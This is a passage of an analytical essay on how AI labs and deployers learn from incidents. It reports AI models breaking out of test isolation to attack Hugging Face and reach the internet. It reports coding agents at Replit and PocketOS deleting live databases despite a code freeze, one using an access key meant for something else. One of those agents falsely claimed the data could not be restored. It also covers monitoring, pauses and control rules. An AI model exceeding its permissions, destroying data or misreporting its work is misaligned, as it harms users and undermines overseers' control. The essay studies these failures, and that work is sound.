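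The on-call staff had come across the unauthorised communication in June, but the leaders in charge on 5 July didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered. As in Argyris's case of the failed product, people in one part of the company had information that the decision-makers lacked.

OpenAI's two accounts, both dated 26 August, differ slightly on how serious this was. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could" and lists weak escalation among the causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

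### A missing rule or a fear of speaking up

Argyris's theory could explain the silence after May, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone held back out of fear. An internal team might have hesitated to report that a colleague's training run was out of control, and the on-call staff might not have wanted to stop an important test over a possible false alarm.

A simpler explanation is that staff didn't know whom to tell or what counted as serious. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Its planned remedies include defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart, so these rules were probably unclear before.

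Some testimony also counts against the fear explanation. OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the incident investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals. If so, fear is a less likely reason for the silence in May, at least among safety staff.

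In the same letter, Korbak and colleagues say they believe that, since the dismissals, people they used to work with are afraid to speak and nobody knows what is allowed. They are one side in a dispute, and three people can't speak for the whole company. But if they are right, written escalation rules may not be enough, because an employee who knows whom to tell may still decide not to.

A monitor that automatically pages the security team avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on an employee who might be confused about the rules or afraid of a manager. This is good for safety, but it also means that faster alerts since August can't show which explanation was right.

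### Monitoring the tests as well as the product

Before the incident, OpenAI's strictest rules applied mainly to release. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards before the company could deploy a model that reached the "High" level of a dangerous ability. The framework also required safeguards during development only if a model reached the next level, "Critical".

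The assumption behind this, that testing is safer than release, is reasonable up to a point. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it, while a model in a closed test has none. But OpenAI had removed safeguards from the July tests to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and it let some models reason for far longer than its products allow. The models also faced many tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

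In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack systems in these exercises, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The test was much riskier than the product in this respect. Because OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model, a pre-release review would never have covered it.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced broader monitoring requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, its next model, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools. These requirements no longer depend on whether OpenAI plans to release the model.

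The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a lab that has a fixed supply of computing and monitors everything gets about a sixth less work out of its models, because what took 100 units of computing now takes 120.

OpenAI has reason to think the money is well spent, because it estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate by running the monitors on an incident whose details it already knew, after improving them specifically to spot this kind of behaviour. They may do less well on a new kind.

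### Who has to give a reason

The August rules also changed what responders should do when they aren't sure whether an alert is real. After an alert of the most serious kind, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could hardly have called it a false positive. If the new rule had applied and the alert had counted as serious enough, they would have had to pause the test two weeks before the break-in.

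This change drops the assumption that a run should continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. It also makes it easier for a nervous employee to stop an expensive run on a hunch. Previously, the employee would have had to defend the decision if nothing turned out to be wrong, but now they can point to the rule.

The new arrangements had their first known test on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

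That is much faster than in the summer, when models regained internet access on 8 July and the tests ran until 19 July, but it is still five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows for the most serious alerts. It isn't clear how OpenAI classed this alert. If it belonged in the most serious class, staff didn't follow the rule. That could be an example of the gap Argyris and Schön described between the principles people state and the ones they act on, though a slow shutdown can also have a purely technical cause.

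OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster way to stop the model would have saved little time. 日本時事新聞 also describes a change that should help more in such cases. When monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically as the security team is paged.

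### Two pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

Much of OpenAI's pause followed from an existing rule, although a pause sounds like the most radical of these measures. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework already required safeguards during development at that level. Pausing until they were in place was therefore mostly single-loop learning, which corrects behaviour under existing rules without changing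 them.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Staff investigated how the agent had reached the internet and added blocks in two independent layers. This was also single-loop learning, because OpenAI repaired the controls meant to prevent unauthorised internet access during training but left the rule against such access unchanged.

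During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In the spring of 2025 the company had released a model despite its testers' unease, so the delay is some evidence that concerns about behaviour can now stop a launch.

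### Justifying a training run in advance

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, built to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

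Their definition is about deployment, whereas OpenAI wants the argument before training. A lab that follows the guidelines has to justify the training run as well as the release. Before the run starts, it has to explain why its training tasks, isolation and monitors are good enough.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* also describes the guidelines' procedure for disagreement. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the people running the training have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

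The dissent report directly addresses the problem Argyris described. Criticising a colleague's plan is less embarrassing when it is your job, and a report with no criticism would make the dissenter look lazy. The report could still become a ritual in which the dissenter raises small objections that are easy to answer. A reader could check for this by counting how often dissent reports change a plan. If every run passes unchanged, the dissenters probably aren't finding many problems.

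Another part of the guidelines could discourage openness. OpenAI wants to count responsibility for the safety case and for incident response in senior leaders' performance reviews. That would give leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but may also give them a reason to want few incidents on the record. The hospital managers who kept two sets of error records had a similar incentive. It would be safer to reward leaders for finding and reporting problems early than for having few of them.

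OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and is still putting this first version of the guidelines into practice. Safety cases are also harder to make for AI models than for aircraft, because each new generation of models can behave in ways that the last one didn't. The guidelines will count as a new rule only once OpenAI has stopped a run over a weak safety case when managers wanted to go ahead.

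### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the most complete account of the new doctrine. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation protects much less. The model therefore has to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing before employees start using it this way.

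The main distinction in the older framework was between a model inside the company and one outside it. Under the new review, moving a model from a closed test to employees' computers no longer counts as a minor internal matter.

| Change | Date | Assumption it gave up | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | Announced 18 August | Safeguards can catch up while training continues | Mostly single-loop |
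| Wider monitoring duty | 18 August | Testing is safer than release | Double-loop |
| Pause unless the alert is false | 18 August | A run continues until someone shows it is dangerous | Double-loop |
| Second pause and new network blocks | 20 September to 1 October | The August controls were enough | Single-loop |
| Safety-case guidelines | 28 September | Only a release needs a justification | Double-loop, if they bind |
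| Staged reviews | 18 November | Use by staff is a minor internal step | Double-loop |

These changes leave some larger assumptions in place. OpenAI still aims to build more capable models, and training resumed after both pauses. The people who judge whether a run is safe work for the company or sit on its foundation's board, apart from the outside assessors it has begun to admit. A lab can question one assumption without questioning all of them, although a critic might say that double-loop learning has to cover the larger ones too. Dropping just the idea that tests are safe would have made a difference in July.

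### Learning or public pressure

The timing suggests that OpenAI changed its rules because the harm became public. It responded to signs of trouble in May, June and early July only with repairs. It introduced the new monitoring rules four weeks after admitting that its models had attacked somebody else.

OpenAI was under a good deal of pressure in those weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details of the attack. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) says that American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August. OpenAI also couldn't have kept the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved.

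However, OpenAI also learned something new from the break-in. In June, a reasonable person might have thought that the isolation would hold well enough, but by late July nobody could. An organisation that learns from evidence would have acted at that point, and so would one that responds only to embarrassment, so the timing doesn't show which kind OpenAI is.

The changes suggest that OpenAI wanted to do more than calm its critics. Most people would have accepted better network security as the answer to a break-in. OpenAI announced that, but it also took on a monitoring overhead of about 20% and published an account of the warnings it had missed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training while Anthropic, which had had incidents of its own that summer, maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a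 pause.

OpenAI told Fortune that the August safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. It gave Astra's test results as a second reason. Nobody had been harmed in those tests, which supports the view that OpenAI can act on evidence alone. But companies have an obvious interest in describing their decisions as foresight, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny when it reached its conclusion about Astra.

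September is a better test because the harm was much smaller. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days after its own monitors caught an agent putting a question to a chatbot. More serious behaviour in June hadn't stopped any tests. But OpenAI was still under pressure in September. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet the US president on 29 September.

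Most likely, the public harm made OpenAI act, and the company's investigation shaped what it did. This fits Argyris's observation that when organisations do manage double-loop learning, it usually takes a crisis and comes long after alert people inside have seen the need.

Waiting for a crisis is a poor way to learn when the next one might be much worse. OpenAI's November policy tries to avoid this by requiring an investigation whenever a safeguard fails, even if no one is harmed. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal group of safety leaders settles disagreements. A team that sees what the internal team saw in May can now raise it under this policy.

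## What a deployer can do when it cannot change the model

When a model that an online shop rents from a lab misbehaves, the shop's most accessible tool is the system prompt, so its staff will probably try changing that first, whatever the cause. An OpenAI employee can ask the company to investigate, and senior staff there can stop a training run, but the shop can do neither.

The lab may also change the model without telling the shop, so a bot that behaved well on Monday could start promising refunds on Thursday even though nobody at the shop had touched it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, notes that users of a hosted service often can't see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a fault once the company has changed something.

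### Checking what reaches the model

The nurses in the hospital study also depended on suppliers they didn't control. Breakdowns in getting information or materials to the nurse accounted for 91% of their problems, and five of the twelve nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed said many problems came from other groups and departments. The shop is worse off in one way, because nobody manages both it and the lab, whereas a senior hospital manager could settle a dispute between a nurse and the linen store.

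The comparison also works in reverse, with the model in the nurse's position and the shop as the supply department. The chatbot answers from what the shop's software gives it, including the prompt, the policy documents and the customer's order. If the software supplies last year's refund policy, the shop can correct the mistake the same day. The hospital figure doesn't show how many chatbot failures start this way, but the shop can check the inputs with little effort and without anyone's permission.

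### Limiting what the model can do

If the inputs are sound and the bot still fails, the shop can narrow the bot's task. The bot might answer questions about sizes and delivery, and pass every question about money to a person. The shop can do this with any model and without finding out why the bot fails, but staff have to take over the work and customers wait longer.

If an agent can take actions, the shop can also remove a permission, which is much more dependable than giving an instruction. Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, a systems engineer's account of working with AI models, calls plain-language instructions "hints, not law" because they make compliance more likely but don't guarantee it. Suppose the shop tells its agent never to delete customer records, and the agent obeys on 999 of every 1,000 occasions when deleting them looks useful. With 20 such occasions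 a week, the chance of at least one deletion within a year is about 65%. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the chance is close to zero and remains so when the lab changes the model.

When a job needs the dangerous permission, the shop can require a person to approve each irreversible action, but people will read the requests only if there are few of them. If the agent pays 300 refunds a month and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes ten hours, while checking only the 30 largest takes one hour. The approval screen should show the amount and account recorded by the payment system, because the agent's summary could be wrong.

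### Controlling which model runs

A deployer can often request an exact version of a model instead of the latest one. That version will keep any faults it has, and the lab will eventually retire it, but the deployer can choose when to switch. If the bot's behaviour changes before then, the deployer can look for the cause in its own prompt and documents first.

Before moving to a new model version, the shop can run its own regression tests, which check that the new version still handles the cases that matter to the business. The lab can't do this because it doesn't know the shop's refund policy or which mistakes have cost the shop money.

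Switching to another lab makes sense if the fault is serious, the current lab won't fix it and a competitor's model doesn't have it. But the shop's saved failures can make a competitor look far better than it is. Suppose the shop has saved 50 chats that its current model got wrong. A competitor's model that fails the same 5% of chats overall, but mostly different ones, would fail only two or three of the 50. The shop should therefore also compare the two models on a fresh random sample of chats.

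Withdrawing the feature is the right choice when the remaining harm outweighs the feature's benefits. Like narrowing the task, it works even when nobody understands the fault, so a small deployer without engineers may need it sooner than a large one.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a customer's live data at Replit, a company whose users build apps by describing them in plain language. Replit was a deployer. The agent was apparently running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

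The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had spent nine days building an app whose test and live versions shared one database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and a file of standing instructions required the agent to get permission before making changes. The agent ran a database command anyway. By SaaStr's count, the command deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

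When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but the project was nine days old, so its explanation is poor evidence of why it ran the command.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, according to The Register's report in the AI Incident Database (*Report 5578*, 2025). The recovery limited the harm. heise adds that the app was a demonstration, though the data was real, and that Lemkin had lost about 100 hours of work.

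Restoring the data ended the emergency but put no new limits on the agent. On 20 July, Lemkin complained that there was no way to enforce a freeze and reported that the agent had broken another one seconds later.

### What Replit changed

That day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The refund and the restored data dealt with this incident, while the other measures changed the product.

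| Problem | Replit's change | What the change leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could alter live data | Separate databases for development and for the live app | Changes to the live database's structure that a customer approves |
| The agent ignored a freeze | A mode for planning without building | An agent that may ignore a freeze while building |
| The agent gave false advice about restoring data | Access to Replit's own documentation | An agent that may still be wrong |

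Replit began making changes quickly. According to its *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of product updates, the agent could now consult the company's documentation, and a new display made it easier to tell the two databases apart. The planning mode followed five weeks later, according to Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025). SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it enforced a freeze.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the customer test it on a copy, and applies it only after the customer approves. A customer who approves without reading can still lose data. For example, if the customer renames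 a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the column's contents.

Replit may have already planned this change and sped it up because of the incident. Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs, lists separate databases among the features Replit was introducing on 15 May, two months before the deletion. If that summary is right, Replit already had the remedy, but it hadn't reached Lemkin's app.

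The change also took a long time to reach everyone. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a feature still in beta. In a forum thread, *Development Database?*, one customer was alarmed to find the label "Development Database" on a database containing real users' data. Another user explained that only the display had changed so far. Some older apps were copied from other apps and shared a database with them. Replit did not shut those databases down until June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. Its documentation includes instructions for customers whose apps stopped working.

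A similar accident in 2026 shows how hard it can be to find every permission an agent has. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported that the agent could afterwards list the safety rules it had broken. According to the hosting company Upsun, the agent had found an access key that was meant for something else but had broad powers over the company's storage. The backups disappeared too, because the storage provider kept them in the same place as the database. About thirty hours passed before the provider's chief executive stepped in to recover the data. To remove a permission, a deployer therefore has to check every key the agent can read, and it should keep a backup that none of those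 keys can delete.

### Telling the lab

Replit's separate databases protect Replit's customers, but they don't help other companies that use the same model. Only Anthropic can change how the model responds to a code freeze, and it needs to know what happened to do that.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the large labs. Developers told them that a useful report includes the model, its exact version, how the user reached it and where the user was, because laws differ between countries. Users can reach the same Claude model through Anthropic's website, its developer interface or another company's coding tool. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. Developers also wanted a way to identify the session, and recipients wanted to know whether the flaw was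 already public, but only two of the forms include a question about prior disclosure.

The shop's record of the day-45 promise contains most of this. An engineer should remove the customer's personal details before sending it. The engineer should also add a failure rate, such as "12 false promises in 200 runs of the attached chat", because a lab employee who tries the chat once will probably see nothing wrong. Finally, the engineer should confirm that the failure happens with the correct refund policy in place, so the lab doesn't blame the shop's documents.

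What happens to a deployer's report depends on the lab's rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked one. Of the policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, 65% gave a timeline for responding, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to change the model. Across all the policies, the promised response times ranged from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible".

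Many of these policies exist to reward people who find security holes, so they exclude many of the problems a deployer runs into. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded five kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection, where text the model reads contains an attacker's instructions | 10 | 4 |
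| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The bot's refund promise was a hallucination, so programmes like these would probably reject the report. Eight companies gave a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the flaw wasn't reproducible, and two said they couldn't patch it.

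Those are reasonable grounds for not paying a reward, since a lab that paid for every false statement would get more claims than it could handle. But the shop then has to report the problem another way, such as through a feedback form or its account manager. Piao and colleagues didn't study what happens to those reports. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers.

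Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that labs publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. They built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that requires only six answers and can send one report to several labs and public databases at once. They leave the question of whether the form speeds up repairs to future research. Neither study counted how many reports end in a fix, so both are better evidence of the obstacles than of how often reports fail.

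### One engineer's routine

While a shop waits for the lab, it still has to keep its staff from having to rediscover the same problem. Andrikopoulos argues that when an expert corrects a model in a chat, the correction is usually lost when the session ends, and the same kind of error returns. Andrikopoulos offers a five-step routine for preventing this, which the shop could apply to the refund promise.

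1. Fix the instance. The employee writes to the customer before anyone discusses a rule.
2. Name the class of error. The rule should prevent at least two different future errors without turning into a platitude. "Never promise a refund on day 45" is too narrow and "be accurate" is too broad, but "never announce a payment that the order system hasn't confirmed" would also cover store credit.
3. Write the rule, with its reason and a line about the incident.
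4. Choose one place for it. If a related rule already exists, strengthen that one, because the error has shown that it isn't working.
5. Record the date, the class and the incident.

Andrikopoulos also asks how each safeguard could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In one home project, asking this exposed a mistake in a list of network addresses allowed to connect. Someone had left out the number after a slash in one entry, so the software would have let any address connect.

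This is one engineer's account of personal projects, and Andrikopoulos deliberately gives no measurements from them. The paper cites an experiment on 124 code changes in which coding agents that had a file of standing instructions finished 28.6% faster at the median. That shows the agents read the file, but it doesn't show that the file kept old errors from recurring.

The routine can also keep adding rules indefinitely, as patching a prompt does. A team that writes two rules a week has to retire 26 a quarter to keep the file the same length. Andrikopoulos therefore wants regular reviews that remove rules which no longer change the model's behaviour. These are hard to identify because the error is absent both when a rule prevents it and when the rule is no longer needed. The suggested test is to have someone who hasn't seen the rule's wording devise tasks likely to provoke the error, then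 run them with and without the rule.

Andrikopoulos prefers to retire a written rule by replacing it with a software check. At the shop, the software could hold back any reply announcing a refund that isn't in the order system. Customers who are owed money would still hear about it, and the prompt would be one line shorter. The software would also log every blocked reply, so the shop could give the lab an up-to-date count of how often the model still makes the mistake.

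## Giving people the time, authority and duty to finish the fix

An engineer at the online shop would probably need only two days to build the check that holds back unconfirmed refund announcements. But the product manager wants a new search feature by Friday, and the check is easy to postpone once the prompt includes a line about refunds. Whether anyone builds it depends on how the shop allocates time, who is responsible for the problem, and whether anyone reviews the problem again.

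### Time that lasts until the work is done

Every engineer interviewed for *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) blamed a lack of time. The researchers spoke to ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supports about 15 space missions, and did five more interviews in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry. All ten engineers at the centre had met the same kinds of failure repeatedly, and all said they had no formal process for reflecting on them. The researchers had expected the centre to be a model of good practice, because a software failure in orbit can end a mission.

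Part of the trouble was that the centre funded work by project, and the money had run out by the time it came to drawing lessons. One engineer called the lack of time "a bad excuse", since fewer repeated failures would save time.

Two of the ten interviewees co-wrote the paper and supplied the list of people to interview. The study is good evidence of what engineers think is stopping them, but it can't show what they would do with more time.

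Anthropic tried giving people that time in April 2026. It reported moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotating some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

An exit criterion keeps the effort going until the system reaches a specified state, whereas a deadline ends it even if the problem remains. The made-up team with 40 working hours a week and 40 faults was getting one new fault each week, and it made headway only when it borrowed 20 hours a week. If a deadline makes it give those hours back after 12 weeks, it still has 36 faults. These leave it four hours a week for fixes that take 16 hours each, so the list starts growing again.

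The team can cope alone only with fewer than 24 faults, because 24 faults leave it 16 hours a week, just enough to fix one. Getting down to 24 takes about 27 weeks, so a manager who takes the hours back at the end of the quarter will lose the benefit of 12 weeks of repairs.

Exit criteria only cover what someone thought to include. Anthropic says its spring effort didn't cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the incidents it disclosed in July came from those evaluations. Its account also doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

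### An owner who can reach other departments

At the shop, customer service writes the refund policy, the product team maintains the prompt, and finance runs the payment system. A product manager who owns the refund problem can edit the prompt that afternoon, but can't make customer service retire its old documents. The owner needs authority over all three departments, or quick access to someone who has it.

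In a study of software repairs at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, Pope and Sillito (2026) cite research on accidents in other industries. It suggests that planned fixes often stall because people have no time, nobody is formally responsible, or nothing makes the work urgent. They also cite a finding that organisations don't rank a long list of recommendations when they regard every item as necessary. Whoever has time then chooses what to do next, and short actions get done before those aimed at complicated causes.

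Tucker's randomised experiment with nurses is good evidence that an accessible owner changes which workarounds people choose under pressure. It doesn't show that the owner would have fixed the supply problem.

### Authority to stop the work

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader for help. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops without anyone having to argue for it, though most pulls don't stop production. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 also makes stopping the default, since responders must pause unless they can show that a serious alert is false.

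The default matters because the person who stops the work may be blamed for the cost of stopping, while someone else bears the cost of carrying on. Suppose taking the shop's bot offline for an hour costs $200 in staff time, and leaving a real fault running costs $2,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%. But an employee who expects a reprimand for wasting $200, and no blame for a fault that began elsewhere, will wait until they are nearly certain the fault is real.

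Toyota's reputation for quality made the cord famous, but the company also gives each small team a leader who has time to respond when a worker pulls it. A firm that installed the cord without the leaders would either stop production constantly or teach its workers not to pull it. Toyota's success therefore doesn't show how much the cord contributes by itself.

Stopping may be easier for an AI lab than for a factory in one respect, because a lab can resume a training run from a saved copy. A pause delays the run and leaves computers idle, but the lab keeps the training already done.

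### Speaking up, and what managers do next

The space centre's engineers seem to have had little trouble asking for help. They all went to the same senior colleague, who once took a call from a project manager in tears because a satellite wouldn't start. The colleague recognised the failure, which someone had fixed three months earlier. But what people learned stayed with whoever had been in the conversation, and some developers left after six months.

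Some interviewees attributed the repeated failures to inexperienced junior engineers. This is a mild form of blame, and it may be partly true, but it makes better training for newcomers look like the answer and draws attention away from the lack of any process for passing on what senior engineers know.

Edmondson's hospital study suggests that people report more errors where they can discuss them openly, but it does not suggest that their organisations fix more problems. Somebody with resources has to respond to a report for the problem to be fixed.

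In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2015) randomly chose hospitals to run an 18-month programme in which senior managers watched front-line work, asked staff what needed improving and worked with them on those improvements. On average, the programme made performance worse.

Work areas that began with easy problems did better, apparently because they acted on more problems. So did areas that made a senior manager responsible for getting problems resolved. Areas that started with the problems most valuable to solve did not succeed. Tucker and Singer did not randomise these choices, so other differences between the areas may explain the results. But the overall result suggests that listening to staff is not enough. Asking them about problems and then doing nothing may discourage them more than not asking at all.

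The finding about easy problems complicates the case for deep fixes. As a compromise, the shop could fix a few small things within days, such as a confusing button on the report form, so that staff see a result while the refund owner works on the harder problem.

### Following a fix until someone has checked it

Wikimedia publishes its incident reports, task lists and code, so Pope and Sillito could follow planned repairs for years afterwards. They found 1,362 proposed actions in 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024. They traced 810 tasks linked to those actions and compared them with 492 randomly chosen tasks that hadn't come from an incident.

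| | Tasks from incidents | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Abandoned | 10.9% | 19.9% |
| Still open | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Median time until closed | 68 days | 29 days |
| Time the slowest quarter exceeded | 447 days | 133 days |

Wikimedia finished most of its planned repairs, which is better than the space centre's engineers might have predicted. It finished a larger share of these incident tasks than of its other tasks, but much of that difference arose because people closed fewer incident tasks as duplicates or invalid. The repairs were also slow. A quarter of those that engineers closed had been open for more than 14 months, and that figure excludes tasks that are still open.

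Engineers gave incident tasks higher priorities, but priority had no measurable relation to how long a task stayed open, except at the top level, "Unbreak Now!". Those tasks took a median of 12 hours and made up under 4% of the total. This fits the complaint about lack of time, since raising a task's priority doesn't give engineers more hours to work on it.

Pope and Sillito also read the comments on 33 tasks, most of them unusually slow for their priority. Some repairs were slow for good reasons, such as needing to see how one change worked before making the next. In other cases, engineers did the urgent part and left the rest, or lost track of a task because nobody clearly owned it. When engineers do only the urgent part, a workaround can end up in the records as an unfinished repair.

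The completion rate may overstate how much Wikimedia finished, because 30% of the proposed actions had no link to a task or a code change. Engineers may have carried out some of these without leaving a record. If they carried out none, about half of all the proposed actions were completed. The study also tracked repairs only until new code entered the shared codebase, so it can't show whether a repair reached the live system or prevented another incident.

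Other organisations keep worse records. A car-industry engineer told Anandayuvaraj and colleagues that action items went into a wiki or an email, and that they didn't know whether anyone made sure the items got done. Several investigations at the engineer's organisation had found the same root cause, but nobody had made fixing it a priority. The space centre's guidelines required staff to document issues, but nobody enforced them.

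The shop could avoid this by letting the owner close the refund problem only after a colleague has rerun the saved test chats on the live version and, a month later, checked a random sample of real chats. Until then, the problem would stay on a list that a senior manager reads.

Only two of these conditions, access to an owner and the conduct of managers, are backed by experiments cited here, and the experiment on managers mostly shows what can go wrong. The evidence for openness is correlational, and the evidence for authority to stop is Toyota's example. Support for protected time comes from interviews, simulations and Du Pont's comparison of plants that weren't chosen at random. The Wikimedia study describes what became of repairs but doesn't compare ways of tracking them.

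### What the law demands after an incident

An organisation that doesn't give people the time, authority and duty to finish a repair may still finish it if someone outside can force it to. As of late 2026, the main rules differ in whether they require a report, an explanation or a remedy.

| Rule | Who it covers | Time to report | Must explain the cause | Must fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No | No |
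| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruption | Must investigate | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced general models | 2 to 15 days | Yes | Must report corrective actions |
| US vehicle recall law | Vehicle makers | 5 working days | Must describe the defect | Yes, free of charge |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to give the cause or say what it will change. The law requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and encourages them for other models.

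Few incidents qualify as reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The reasons are in the definitions, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) review in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

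Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether an incident shows greater risk until they have the information a report would contain. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they have the same problem. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues present California's law as a first step towards better evidence, and say the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

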